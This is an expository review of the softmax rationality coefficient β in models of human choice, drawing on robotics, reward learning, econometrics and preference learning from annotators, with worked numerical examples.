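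Suppose the goal is 5 metres ahead and the woman can take a one-metre step in any of eight directions. The robot considers only three values of β, all equally likely at first. A step straight ahead makes her total walk 5 metres, and a forward diagonal step makes it 5.35 metres.

| | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that she steps straight ahead | 14% | 28% | 94% |
| Chance that she steps diagonally left | 13% | 20% | 3% |
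| Robot's belief after a step straight ahead | 10% | 21% | 69% |
| Robot's belief after a step diagonally left | 37% | 55% | 8% |

If she steps diagonally to avoid spilled coffee that the robot can't see, the robot's belief in β = 10 falls from 33% to 8%. Its predicted chance that she would step straight if she faced the same choice again falls from 45% to 28%.

Between observations, the robot moves its belief slightly back towards an even spread, so that older movements count for less. This forgetting lets it regain confidence faster. Suppose the woman made six diagonal movements in a row, each with the probabilities in the table. Without forgetting, she would then have to make ten straight movements before β = 10 again looked more likely than β = 1. If the robot moved its belief a tenth of the way towards an even spread after every observation, three would be enough.

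For each β, the robot calculates the probability that she will be at each position after one step, two steps and so on. It then averages these predictions, weighting each by the probability it assigns to that β. At high values of β, the predicted positions form a narrow band leading to the goal. At low values, they spread out in all directions, so the robot leaves her more room. It rejects any path on which the chance of a collision exceeds 1% at any moment, and it replans as its predictions change.

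Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated quadcopter flew through the same space. They compared a version that updated β with two that fixed it at 0.05 and 10. When the quadcopter's model was complete, all three versions performed about equally well. When people had to avoid a coffee spill missing from the model, the version that updated β almost always kept a safe distance. The other two came closer to the person and took longer to reach their destination. In a third test, people walked to two known goals and then back to their starting point, which was not a goal in the model. All three versions kept similar distances from the person, but the one that updated β was several seconds faster.

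These results show that updating β can improve on both extremes. They don't show how much it would improve on a moderate fixed value, such as 1, which the researchers did not test. The recorded walkers also couldn't react to the drone.

The robot with a fixed β of 0.05 came closer to people who were avoiding the spill, even though its predictions were the most spread out, possibly because a very low β amounts to predicting that a person will wander at random. Someone who takes nine one-metre steps in random directions typically ends up about 3 metres from where she started, while someone walking steadily to an unknown goal ends up 9 metres away. So although Fisac and colleagues don't interpret a low β as irrationality, their formula still predicts that the person's steps will be almost random.

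### How quickly β falls

A warning that its model is wrong helps a robot only if it comes in time. Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021) calculated the shortest time in which a robot could discover such an error in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*. In their simulation, the robot assumes that a pedestrian in a bookshop is walking to the door. It considers two values of β, 0 and 1, and observes her about every 0.45 seconds. The researchers searched for the movements that would bring its belief in β = 0 to 90% as fast as possible.

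When the two values started out equally likely, detection took between 0.9 and 2.72 seconds, or two to six observations, depending on where she was. She could walk up to 1.6 metres in that time. Detection was fastest in open space near the door, where she could walk directly away from it. It took longer in a cramped corner because every available route was at first compatible with heading for the door.

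The robot also took longer if it began with more trust in its model. Raising the probability of β = 0 from 50% to 90% takes evidence that multiplies the odds by 9. Starting from 10%, the evidence has to multiply the odds by 81, which takes twice as many observations if each is equally informative. All these times are best cases, since a real pedestrian has no reason to choose the movements that would expose the robot's error soonest.

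### Distracted drivers and neural predictors

*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) uses β in a different way that avoids predicting random movement. Its safety monitor for a self-driving car overrides the car's planner when a collision might otherwise become unavoidable. Such monitors usually guard against every movement another car could physically make, which is safe but makes them intervene too often.

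Their monitor ignores movements to which its model of the other driver assigns very low probability. In the model, one driver takes the lead and the other adapts, and the car estimates both the other driver's role and β. As β falls, more movements become likely enough to guard against, until the monitor again guards against almost anything the other driver could do.

In simulated merges into a roundabout, when the other driver behaved as the model assumed, this monitor intervened about a fifth as often as one that guarded against everything. The researchers also simulated a distracted driver, who kept the controls constant and ignored the other car. With that driver, the monitor intervened almost as often as the fully cautious one, and there were no collisions. When they removed only the estimation of β, the collision rate with the distracted driver was 25%.

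The method also works without a reward function. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, apply it to a neural network that predicts another car's steering and acceleration as a mean and a variance. They divide the variance by β, so a β of 1 leaves the prediction unchanged, while a β of 0.04 makes its standard deviation five times as large.

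They tested the method on two recorded traffic scenes of kinds rare in the network's training data. In one, a driver made a U-turn from the far lane as a simulated self-driving car approached at 21 metres per second. With β, the car detected the danger 52 metres before the stop line and stopped in time. Without it, the car detected the danger at 10 metres and crashed. The results were similar in the other scene, where a driver ran a stop sign. Two scenes are not much evidence, especially since the researchers tuned the lowest allowed β by hand to work on both. But the application supports interpreting β as model confidence, because the network doesn't represent the driver as pursuing a reward and so β can't measure how well she pursues one.

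### Using β to learn what someone wants

A robot learning what someone wants must not only predict her movements but also decide whether each action should change its beliefs about her reward. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) address this in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* by estimating the reward and β together.

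Their robot arm moves a cup from a shelf to a table. It considers 19 ways of weighting three features: the efficiency of the movement, the cup's distance from the table and its distance from a laptop. It pairs these with nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100, and updates the probability of each of the 171 combinations after every demonstration. Each weight vector has length one, which fixes the reward scale so that the values of β are comparable.

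Twelve people guided the robot's arm by hand. When the researchers asked them to keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights and a high β from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a distance the robot had no feature for, the robot's belief spread almost evenly over all the weights and settled on the lowest values of β. When β is so low, a demonstration barely changes what the robot believes about the person's wishes.

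The researchers suggest several responses when β is low for every set of weights. A robot working alongside someone could stop and ask what she means, while one carrying out a task for her could ignore the correction. Horter and colleagues discount answers in a similar way, but they lower β when a language model flags a possible bias, not when the answers fit the reward model poorly.

Full demonstrations take time, so Bobu and colleagues also developed a faster method for occasions when someone pushes the arm to correct it. The method compares her push with the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount:

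β = k / [2c × (effort of her push − least effort needed)]

Effort is the squared size of the push, k is the number of dimensions in which she can push, and c is the penalty the model assigns to effort. If she pushes the cup straight down towards the table, she wastes little effort and β is high, but if she is trying to turn the cup upright and moves it towards the table only by accident, most of her effort looks wasted and β is low. To decide when β is too low, the researchers collected corrections from another 12 people whose aims they knew.

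They then tested the method in a user study with 12 new participants, who corrected the arm while it carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. In half of the tasks, the robot's model lacked the feature that needed correcting. In those tasks, the robot's final movements were significantly closer to the desired ones when it estimated β than when β was fixed. In the other tasks, the difference was not significant.

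Participants also reported that the robot changed fewer things they had not meant to change. They did not find it significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This makes sense because a low β can keep a robot from drawing the wrong conclusion about what people want without helping it reach the right one.

To learn the right reward function, the robot needs a new feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021), the robot asks for help when β falls below a set threshold. The person then guides the arm from places where the missing feature is strong to places where it is weak, for example from directly above a laptop to a comfortable distance away. The robot trains a small neural network to represent the feature, adds it to the reward function and reinterprets the original correction. This is worth the person's time only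 if a missing feature caused the low β. If the cause was a clumsy push, the robot will ask her to teach it a feature that doesn't exist.

### A poor model or a poor chooser?

β may also stay high when a feature is missing. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a model with many possible reward functions may contain one that explains almost any single input fairly well. The robot will then mistake the missing feature for slight noise. A robot with a rich enough model might conclude, for instance, that the woman avoiding the coffee likes to walk on the left side of rooms.

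Something similar happened in one of their tests. People again tried to keep the cup away from their bodies, but from a different starting position, and some of their movements also kept it well away from the laptop. From one such demonstration, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Other people moved the cup past the laptop without avoiding it, and one such demonstration produced a low β. The researchers' remedy is to collect many varied demonstrations, since a wrong hypothesis may fit one of them but is unlikely to fit them all.

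When β falls, the person may be acting erratically or the robot's model of her may be missing something. The cause hardly matters for avoiding collisions. A drunk walker and a sober one stepping around a spill that the model leaves out are both hard to predict, and the robot should give both more room. But the cause does matter to a robot that is learning what someone wants. If the person is clumsy, the robot should keep its features and collect more demonstrations, because random errors tend to average out. If the model is missing a feature, the robot should find out what it is.

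A low β can mean that the person chose poorly or that the robot's model of the person is wrong, and the value alone doesn't show which. In the roundabout simulations, Tian and colleagues also tested a model that assumed other drivers would ignore the self-driving car. β stayed low even when the other driver was perfectly rational, because the driver was responding to the car, which the model did not allow for. In the laptop task, the robot had the right feature, but two people brought the cup too close. The most likely β was about 100 for one of the best demonstrations and only about 1 for all 12 combined. The formula for corrections has the same weakness, because a clumsy push wastes effort and a push whose purpose the robot doesn't know appears to waste it too.

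In one case, it isn't clear which explanation is right. When Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup close to the table, the robot's formula favoured pushing it down at once and then sliding it along just above the surface. Most people lowered it gradually, which seemed more natural to them. The robot's model treated their demonstrations as noisy, even though it had a feature for distance from the table. People may have demonstrated that feature poorly, or it may not have captured what they thought the task was. Bobu and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't distinguish an incomplete reward model from an incorrect softmax rule.

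A learner could do better by looking at the pattern of errors. In the walking example, a diagonal step to the left has the same probability as one to the right at every value of β. If ten people pass the same spot and all step diagonally, the robot's belief about β will be the same whether they all go left or five go each way. But if the steps were random errors, all ten would go to the same side only 0.2% of the time. A shared detour is therefore strong evidence that the model is missing something, while errors scattered evenly around the predicted path are more likely to be noise. This evidence is not conclusive, because people can also share a mistake, such as believing that a dry patch of floor is wet.

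## Omitted features: the coefficient as a measure of what the model leaves out

The woman who steps around spilled coffee looks erratic only to a robot that can't see the spill. Many economists allow that any chooser may, like her, be perfectly consistent, and they use the random term in the chooser's score to stand for influences that are missing from the observer's data. On this reading, β measures how strongly the features in the model affect the person's choices compared with the features it omits.

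### Consistent choosers and ignorant observers

The economist Daniel McFadden developed the standard version of the model in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, a 1972 working paper published in 1974. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019), which starts from McFadden's model, treats a person's utility as random because it depends partly on personal attributes the researcher can't observe. McFadden's *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* (1978) assumes a "classical, economically rational consumer" who compares the available homes and chooses the best one. McFadden later explained in ACCESS Magazine (2002) that if tastes vary across a population, the probability of each choice depends on the options' attributes in a predictable way.

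Economists usually credit *The structure of random utility models* (Manski, 1977) with sorting the observer's ignorance into four kinds. For example, a researcher studying how people travel to work may not know how crowded each train is (an unobserved attribute of an option) or that one commuter gets travel-sick (an unobserved characteristic of a person). She may also have the wrong journey times (measurement error) or use income as an imperfect proxy for how much a commuter minds paying. Each gap makes some commuters look erratic even if none of them makes a mistake.

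The researcher may also not know which options a person had. According to *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), Manski proposed a model in which people draw their sets of options from a distribution that the researcher doesn't know. For example, a diner who always prefers fish will order it 80% of the time if the kitchen runs out of fish one evening in five. An observer who sees only the printed menu will conclude that she makes mistakes or that her preference is weak.

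### How hidden differences lower β

Suppose a woman chooses between A and B many times and always takes the option that is better overall. A is always better by one unit on the features the learner can see. The remaining difference, which only she can see, varies from one choice to the next and follows a bell curve centred on zero.

| Standard deviation of the unseen difference | How often she picks A | β that a softmax learner infers |
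|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 3.76 |
| 1 | 84% | 1.67 |
| 2 | 69% | 0.81 |
| 4 | 60% | 0.40 |

Doubling the spread of the unseen difference roughly halves β, although the woman is equally careful in every row. The learner can also raise β by measuring more features. If the standard deviation is 2, the variance is 4. Measuring a feature that accounts for 3 of those 4 leaves a standard deviation of 1, which raises β from 0.81 to 1.67. If the learner measured everything, it could predict every choice and β would have no upper limit.

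This reading also changes what a program should do for her. In the row where she picks A 69% of the time, if her other choices are mistakes, she gains 0.69 units on average compared with always taking B, and a program that always chose A for her would raise this gain to 1. If she never errs, her choices gain her 1.40 units on average, and the same program would reduce the gain to 1.

This example assumes that the unseen difference is unrelated to the visible one, which is often unrealistic. *Dissecting the random component of utility* reviews a large body of research and concludes that the random term is unlikely to be independent of the features in the model, or to have the same variance across people, times or places.

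Suppose a woman looking for a flat values an extra step of floor space and an extra step of daylight equally, at one unit each. Larger flats tend to be on busier roads, and the noise that comes with each extra step of floor space lowers a flat's value to her by half a unit. A learner without data on noise will infer that she cares half as much about space as about daylight. No value of β can correct this, because β scales the effects of both features equally. The learner may still predict her choices well as long as larger flats are noisier, but it will underestimate how much she values a large flat on a quiet street.

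In the card task of Drugowitsch and colleagues, each question had a right answer and people were trying to find it, so hidden reasons are not a plausible explanation for their random errors, although an observer could always claim that an erratic choice had one.

### Fixed goals and changing goals

A learner can also leave out a person's goals, as with the pedestrian who suddenly turns and runs the other way. Baker and colleagues compared how well their three models of such behaviour predicted people's judgments about figures in mazes.

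In the first experiment, participants judged a figure's goal as it moved. In the second, 16 new participants saw longer stretches of the same paths and judged what the figure's goal had been at an earlier point. The table gives the best-fitting β for each model and the correlation between its predictions and people's judgments.

| Model of the figure's goals | β, judging during the movement | Correlation | β, judging afterwards | Correlation |
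|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| Goals can change | 2.0 | 0.97 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| One stop on the way | 2.5 | 0.93 | 1.0 | 0.58 |

In the first experiment, β was four or five times as high in the two richer models as in the simplest, which treated more of the movements as noise.

These values indicate how much noise the onlookers seemed to allow for. They don't describe the figures' minds, since the researchers drew the paths themselves. The second experiment makes this clear, because the β of the changing-goals model fell from 2 to 0.5 although the figures followed the same paths. Baker and colleagues suggest two reasons for the drop: the new instructions said that scientists weren't sure how the figures decided where to go, and judging in hindsight may have been harder.

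A model with enough possible goals can explain any path, so a richer model isn't always better. Someone who strays slightly from the direct route home might have wanted to stop at each place she passed. Baker and colleagues deal with this by giving more complex goals a lower prior probability. An errand is then the better explanation only if the detour is large or the person makes it repeatedly. The best evidence for an errand is that the person passes through the same spot from several different starting points.

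A third experiment tested this with 23 people, who saw a figure's earlier paths and predicted its route from a new starting point. The model that included a stop on the way had a correlation of 0.96 with their predictions, with a β of 5, while the changing-goals model, which had done best in the other experiments, reached only 0.54. The changing-goals model treated each detour as an arbitrary change of mind, so it predicted more of them. Such a model reduces the noise in a person's steps only by adding noise to her goals, and it doesn't help a learner predict what she will do next.

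### Many people, one coefficient

A learner often doesn't know who gave each answer, either. Suppose 60% of annotators always prefer reply A and 40% always prefer reply B. If the learner pools their answers, it will find log-odds of 0.41 in favour of A, the same as for one person who picks A 60% of the time. It will predict that an annotator asked twice will give the same answer only 52% of the time, when in fact each annotator would always repeat her answer. It may also estimate that giving everyone A does little harm, although 40% of them always prefer B.

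*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information hidden context and defines it as anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward model. It can be a circumstance that only the annotator knows, the annotator's identity, or the criterion she used. The paper also includes irrational mistakes, treating a momentary error in valuing an option as another hidden variable. In its mathematics, a person always picks the option she values more once the hidden context is fixed, so noise in her choices is described in the same way as information the observer lacks.

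The main example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that including this information lowers utility by 1 unit for each richer student and raises it by 20 for each poorer student, and that 80% of students are richer. Average utility rises by 3.2 units, but 80% of comparisons favour answers without the information, so the learner will train the chatbot to leave it out.

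Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under a mild technical condition, the learner does rank options by their average value if the hidden part of the value is independent across options and has the same distribution for each. The grant example breaks this assumption because the information divides students much more than most other content does. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that without such assumptions, no method can always recover the right ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

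Instead, a learner that has unlimited data and can assign any reward to each option ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores an option by how often it beats the others on average. Suppose annotators compare three replies, each pair equally often, and 55% of them rank the replies A, B, C while 45% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to either alternative. But everyone prefers B to C, so B wins 72.5% of its comparisons, while A wins 55%. The fitted softmax rule therefore puts B first and predicts that 63% of people prefer B to A, when only 45% do. Changing β doesn't help, because it only rescales the fitted rewards.

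*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on this problem. It criticises the usual approach for treating disagreement as noisy evidence about one shared standard, when people may simply have different values. According to the survey, Borda count favours replies that most people find acceptable over replies that divide opinion, which some may consider an advantage. Many developers treat disagreement as noise and replace split votes with the majority's verdict before training. This amounts to a different voting rule and can change which reply wins. In the three-reply example, it would put A first.

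Pooling can also make people's choices look more complicated than they are. Each annotator in the example has a simple, consistent ranking, but no single softmax rule fits their combined choices. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) works out which pooled patterns could be a weighted average of the choices of individuals who each follow a given type of model. In some of these models, only the difference in utility affects the choice, while in others some pairs are harder to compare. A pair with unexpectedly inconsistent answers may therefore be hard to compare, or people may disagree about it.

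Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the learner estimate a range of rewards for each reply. In one version, it estimates the average and spread of each reply's reward, and the probability of a choice depends on the difference between the two averages divided by the combined spread. In effect, each pair of replies has its own β, which is low when hidden context strongly affects either reply.

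They tested the idea on a dataset in which raters had judged half of the comparisons by how helpful the replies were and the other half by how harmless. When the learner was trained on the helpfulness data alone, the replies themselves accounted for 89% of the estimated variation in reward. For the harmlessness data alone, the figure was 77%. When they combined the two sets without labeling them, the figure fell to 53%. A single β would also have fallen, but it wouldn't have shown which replies were affected.

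The researchers also used the spread to make the reward model more cautious. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get harmful replies out of a chatbot. The standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful reply higher for 25% of them. A version that scored each reply near the bottom of its estimated range did so for 13%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. A wide range doesn't show what the hidden context is, because careless raters could produce one just as conflicting criteria could.

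### Differences in scale and differences in taste

If the learner knows who gave each answer, it can estimate separate rewards for each person. It then has to decide whether people differ in β or in what they want, the same problem as with the two annotators. Economists call differences in β scale heterogeneity and differences in what people want taste heterogeneity. *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* (Hess and Train, 2017) defines scale heterogeneity in terms of omitted features. Someone whose choices depend mostly on factors outside the model has small weights on everything inside it, so her choices look more random to the researcher.

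Several economists have tried to estimate the two kinds of difference separately. A common method gives each person a set of weights, such as how much she minds travel time and cost, and multiplies all of them by a personal scale. Greene and Hensher used such a model (*Does scale heterogeneity across individuals matter?*, 2010). Hess and Rose accept that scale may differ between people, but argue that these models can't separate it from taste (*Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, 2012). Choices reveal only the product of scale and weights, and the weights may be correlated across people for reasons other than scale.

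They illustrate this with 17,020 choices by 2,197 people in Denmark, who chose between routes that differed in travel time and cost. When they assumed that each weight followed a bell curve across the population, adding a personal scale raised the log-likelihood, a standard measure of fit, by 307 points. This improvement does not necessarily show that people differ in scale, because multiplying the weights by a random scale also changes the shape of their distribution, and the new shape may fit better.

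Hess and Rose then repeated the analysis with lognormal distributions, which have a long right tail and keep each weight on the correct side of zero. The product of two lognormal variables is also lognormal, so multiplying the weights by a personal scale can't change the shape of their distributions. When the model already allowed the two weights to be correlated, adding the scale now improved the fit by less than 3 points, and its estimated spread was not statistically different from zero. The data are equally compatible with differences in β and with correlated tastes, so this result doesn't show that everyone in Denmark has the same β.

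Hess and Train give an example of such correlated tastes. Some buyers of efficient appliances respond strongly both to rebates and to cheap loans. They may care less about other things, including things missing from the data, or they may like both kinds of offer. Other buyers dislike borrowing and so prefer rebates, which pushes the correlation the other way, and the data show only the combined result.

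Differences in income raise the same problem. Suppose a poorer commuter will pay £10 to save an hour and a richer one will pay £20. A pound may matter half as much to the richer commuter, or an hour may matter twice as much. If both commuters have the same β, the explanations predict different choices, because the richer one should be more decisive in the second case. But if the richer commuter's β is half as large in the second case, both explanations predict the same choices. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (Hess, 2026) points out that researchers can distinguish two models of this kind only if they assume that everyone's random term has the same variance. A program that has to decide which commuter should get the faster route would need the correct explanation.

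A learner can't avoid the problem by assuming that its parameters are unrelated. Hess shows that if people's sensitivity to cost is unrelated to what they would pay to save an hour, then people who mind cost more must also mind time more. If their sensitivities to cost and time are unrelated instead, then people who mind cost more must be willing to pay less to save an hour. Either assumption may be false, and the learner's conclusions depend on which one it makes.

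Hess and Rose recommend relating β to measured facts about the person or the task, or combining choices with separate evidence about how carefully people answered. They warn that even these methods may capture something other than scale.

### People who are still finding out what they like

A person's preferences may stay the same while her knowledge of them changes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives the example of someone who samples films from many genres before finding out that she likes thrillers best. The feature missing from the learner's model is what she believed about each genre when she chose.

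Suppose she enjoys thrillers two units more than comedies and has a β of 1 throughout. At first she expects to enjoy them equally and picks thrillers half the time. Later she knows her taste and picks them 88% of the time. If the record contains equal numbers of choices from each period, thrillers make up 69% of them. A learner that ignores the change will estimate the product of β and the reward difference at 0.8 instead of 2, and could wrongly infer that she is noisy or nearly indifferent.

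What a learner can recover depends on what it assumes about her. The paper proves that if the learner assumes only that her average loss from not choosing the best option shrinks towards zero, it can find out which option is best, but no method can guarantee finding out how much better that option is. If she follows the softmax rule with a known β and her beliefs become accurate fast enough, the learner can also estimate the rewards, given a convention that fixes their total. Her mistakes are then informative because the learner knows how she makes them.

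### Prediction and its limits

The best argument for using β as a catch-all is that it can predict choices without explaining them. If hidden influences vary in the same way next month as they did last month, a β estimated from old choices will predict how often people make similar choices in future, whether they were distracted, had private reasons or disagreed with each other.

Economists can also let the weights in the softmax rule vary across people. McFadden and Train (2000) prove in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* that such a mixture can approximate any random utility model as closely as one likes. That is a good reason to use these mixtures for forecasting, but it also means that a good fit is little evidence of why people choose as they do. The result doesn't apply to a rule with a single β for everyone.

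Defenders can add that β is no worse in this respect than other statistical quantities, since every parameter has meaning only relative to some model, as Canen and Ramsay (2023) argue in *Quantifying Theory in Politics*. But some parameters are more useful than others because they stay the same when circumstances change, and there is no particular reason to expect that of a parameter that absorbs whatever the model omits.

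If the tea drinker who has coffee after a bad night sleeps badly one night in ten, she will choose tea 90% of the time, and a learner that knows nothing about her sleep will estimate log-odds of 2.2 for tea. Then she has a baby and sleeps badly every other night. The learner still expects tea on 90% of mornings, but she has it on 50%. Once it has enough new data, it will lower its estimate to zero and conclude that she no longer prefers tea or has begun to choose at random. A learner that recorded how she slept could have predicted her choice every morning, before and after the baby.

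A program that acts on its model can also change the features it leaves out. Suppose drivers usually take the main road but switch to a side road when they hear about a traffic jam. A navigation program without traffic data will treat the switches as noise and recommend the main road to everyone. If enough drivers follow this advice, jams will become more common. Drivers who ignore the advice will then have good reason to take the side road more often, so the program's estimate of β will be out of date.

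## Systematic errors: what no value of the coefficient can express

The readings of β explain erratic choice differently, but they all use the softmax rule. Under this rule, if A is better than B by d units, the log-odds of choosing A are β × d. When β is zero or positive, the log-odds can't be negative, so the probability of choosing A is at least one half. No such β can describe a person who picks the worse of two options more often than the better one, however noisy, unskilled or inattentive she is.

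Adding lapses doesn't remove this limit, because it mixes a probability of at least one half with a probability of exactly one half. Letting β vary between people or questions doesn't remove it either, because the average of probabilities that are all at least one half is also at least one half. A negative β can bring the probability below one half, but it reverses every choice it applies to, including those the person would have got right. Rational inattention can also do this, but only because that model adds a term for habit, as when the woman buying lunch went to the canteen on 53% of the days when the truck was better.

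Real people can choose the correct one of two options less than half the time. Horter and colleagues give the example of a psychology problem about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate. People judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

Suppose a systematic bias leads annotators to pick the worse of two answers three times in four, so the log-odds in favour of the worse answer are 1.1. A learner that can assign any reward to each answer will then rate the worse one higher whatever positive β it assumes. The assumed β changes only the size of the gap, which is 1.1/β, or 0.22 units at β = 5, 1.1 at β = 1 and 11 at β = 0.1.

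A low β can delay the mistake. Suppose the learner considers only two hypotheses: either the better answer is ahead by one unit, or the worse one is. At β = 0.1, each choice multiplies the odds that the chosen answer is ahead by only about 1.1. But after 100 choices, 75 of them for the worse answer, the odds favour the wrong hypothesis by 148 to 1.

### Misjudged risks

In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) tested this limit on people choosing whether to take a risk. In one task, a person and a robot arm stacked cups into a tower. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. Most of the 50 people who answered online preferred the stable tower.

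The researchers fitted two models to these choices and measured the gap between predicted and actual behaviour on a logarithmic scale, where lower is better. The softmax rule, with expected points as the reward, scored −1.3. If the logarithm is natural, a model would get this score by predicting an even split when about 85% of people chose the stable tower, and an even split is the closest the softmax rule can get to their choices.

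The other model scored −8.7. It uses cumulative prospect theory, a description of how people distort amounts and probabilities, and then applies the softmax rule to the distorted values. For example, suppose people perceive an amount as that amount raised to the power 0.8. The sure 20 points then feel like 11.0, and the gamble feels like 8.3. With a coefficient of 0.41, the rule predicts that 75% of people will build the stable tower.

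In this model, the coefficient instead measures how consistently people act on their distorted view of the options. Raising it makes them choose the stable tower more often, so they make more mistakes if that choice is wrong.

Ten people then built towers with a real robot and chose the stable tower in 75% of trials. When the robot used the ordinary softmax model, it often reached for a cup that the person wanted. With the risk-aware model, people finished sooner and the robot's arm travelled a shorter distance.

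In a second task, 30 people imagined driving a rental car towards a yellow light. They could accelerate and risk a $500 ticket, or stop and pay a fine for returning the car late. Most chose to stop even when the light turned red only 5% of the time, although accelerating was then better on average. When the light turned red 95% of the time, stopping was the better choice and the two models predicted equally well. People also chose correctly in 93% of the trials where one option was far better, so the bias mattered mainly when the options were close in value.

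These people may not have been making mistakes. Someone who gives up one point on average to avoid a gamble may prefer certainty. The online participants had also seen the unstable tower succeed in only one video out of five. If they suspected that its true chance of success was below 19%, the stable tower was the better choice even on average. The one-half limit applies only after an analyst has decided what the reward is, and a learner that counts certainty as part of the reward can fit these choices without assuming any bias.

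A third experiment is harder to explain by a taste for safety. Seventeen people found their way through two mazes, with a two-minute limit on each. In one choice, 12 of them gave up a sure reward of 2 for a 5% chance of 25, which is worth 1.25 on average. In another, 15 avoided a road worth 1.6 on average because it carried a 5% chance of losing 10, and took one worth about 0.9. At least 10 people must therefore have sought a risk in the first choice and avoided one in the second.

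Both choices make sense if people treat a 5% chance as if it were, say, 13%. The long shot then seems worth 3.3, and the risky road only 0.3. This looks more like a misjudgment than a preference, though some players may have added up the rewards incorrectly in the time they had.

### Mistakes that repeat

An error can also be systematic in one person without being common to everyone. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes someone who can walk to work by any of three routes. Route B is the shortest, but she takes route A four days in a row. Most people would expect her to take A again on the fifth day, but the softmax rule still predicts B.

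Suppose a person chooses between A and B every morning, A is worse by one unit, and β is 2. The noisy-rational model gives her a 12% chance of choosing A each time. The probability that she chooses A four mornings in a row is about 1 in 5,000, but if she does, the model still predicts a 12% chance for the fifth. Laidlaw and Dragan derive from the formula that a person's past actions add no information about her next one if the learner already knows the reward, the situation and β.

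If the learner revises β while the reward is known, the value that best fits four mistakes in a row is zero, which predicts A only half the time. Revising the reward would let the learner predict A correctly, but it would then conclude that she prefers the longer walk, and a program acting on this conclusion might choose long routes for her elsewhere.

Laidlaw and Dragan apply the softmax rule to policies instead of single actions. A policy gives the probability of each action in every situation the person might face. In the simplest version of the example, she chooses once between "always A" and "always B". She has a 12% chance of choosing "always A", but after observing one morning the learner knows which habit she has and predicts it from then on. The full method also allows for looser habits, so the learner's belief changes more gradually.

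Both models had to predict each player's next action in recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. Each game lasted about three minutes. In all three kitchen layouts, the ordinary softmax model did no better than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as one trained to imitate recordings of other people's games.

Repeated mistakes do not account for all of this difference. Most of the recorded actions consisted of standing still, which the softmax model did not predict. When the researchers removed those actions, the softmax model improved but still did worse than the other two models. They had also set β to 10 because noisier simulated players earned almost nothing, not because that value best fitted the human players.

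Under the new model, the one-half limit still applies to a person the learner hasn't observed. Before the first morning, the model still makes it more likely that she has settled on the better route. It suits mistakes that differ between people and persist in each person. If three quarters of annotators share the same bias, a learner that uses this model to infer their reward will still favour the worse answer.

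### One coefficient fitted to biased people

Laidlaw and Dragan conclude that if the softmax rule can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, a learner can't infer the correct reward from behaviour alone. This conclusion is too strong, because a learner may get the reward roughly right with a wrong model of the person, and a well-chosen β can help.

Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with three kinds of bias. Some were short-sighted, some paid too much attention to the most intense moment of an experience, and some were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. The simulated people moved around a grid of coloured squares, and the learner had to infer how much they valued each colour. No positive β describes such a person correctly, but the researchers still estimated one for each kind of bias, using practice tasks in which the learner knew the reward.

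The fitted β gave better results than β = 1 for the short-sighted people and for those who focused on intense moments, but it didn't help with optimism or pessimism. In a test that combined the first two biases, the researchers measured regret, which is 0 if the learner does as well as it would with the true reward and 1 if it does no better than acting at random. Regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with a correct model of the biases.

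A fitted β helps by limiting the damage from large mistakes. If a person chooses an option that is 5 units worse than the alternative, the true reward function gives her choice a probability of 0.7% at β = 1 but 27% at β = 0.2. A single mistake of this size can lead the learner to reject the true reward function at the higher β, while at the lower one, other choices can still correct the error. But if the bias misleads people about every question that bears on some feature, no choices will correct it, and a low β only delays the wrong conclusion.

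The method's success also depends on whether one β suits many tasks. For short-sighted people, the best-fitting value was similar whatever they wanted. It varied more for optimists and pessimists, so a value estimated in practice tasks was less useful later. In a study with seven real people, fitting β helped the learner when they gave demonstrations with deliberately slippery controls. Fitting β made little difference when they compared two routes, because they rarely made mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues caution against treating all human behaviour as softmax choice.

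### A separate coefficient for each judgement

Instead of one value for all of a person's choices, Horter and colleagues give every judgement its own β. Each training example contains a question, two answers and a label that records which answer the annotator preferred. A language model acting as a judge then estimates the probability D that the preferred answer reflects a cognitive bias. The method converts this estimate into a coefficient:

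β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β equals one half, and k controls how sharply β falls around it. On the larger of their two datasets, the researchers used θ = 0.4 and k = 30, which gives these values.

| Judged chance of bias (D) | β |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.998 |
| 35% | 0.82 |
| 40% | 0.50 |
| 45% | 0.18 |
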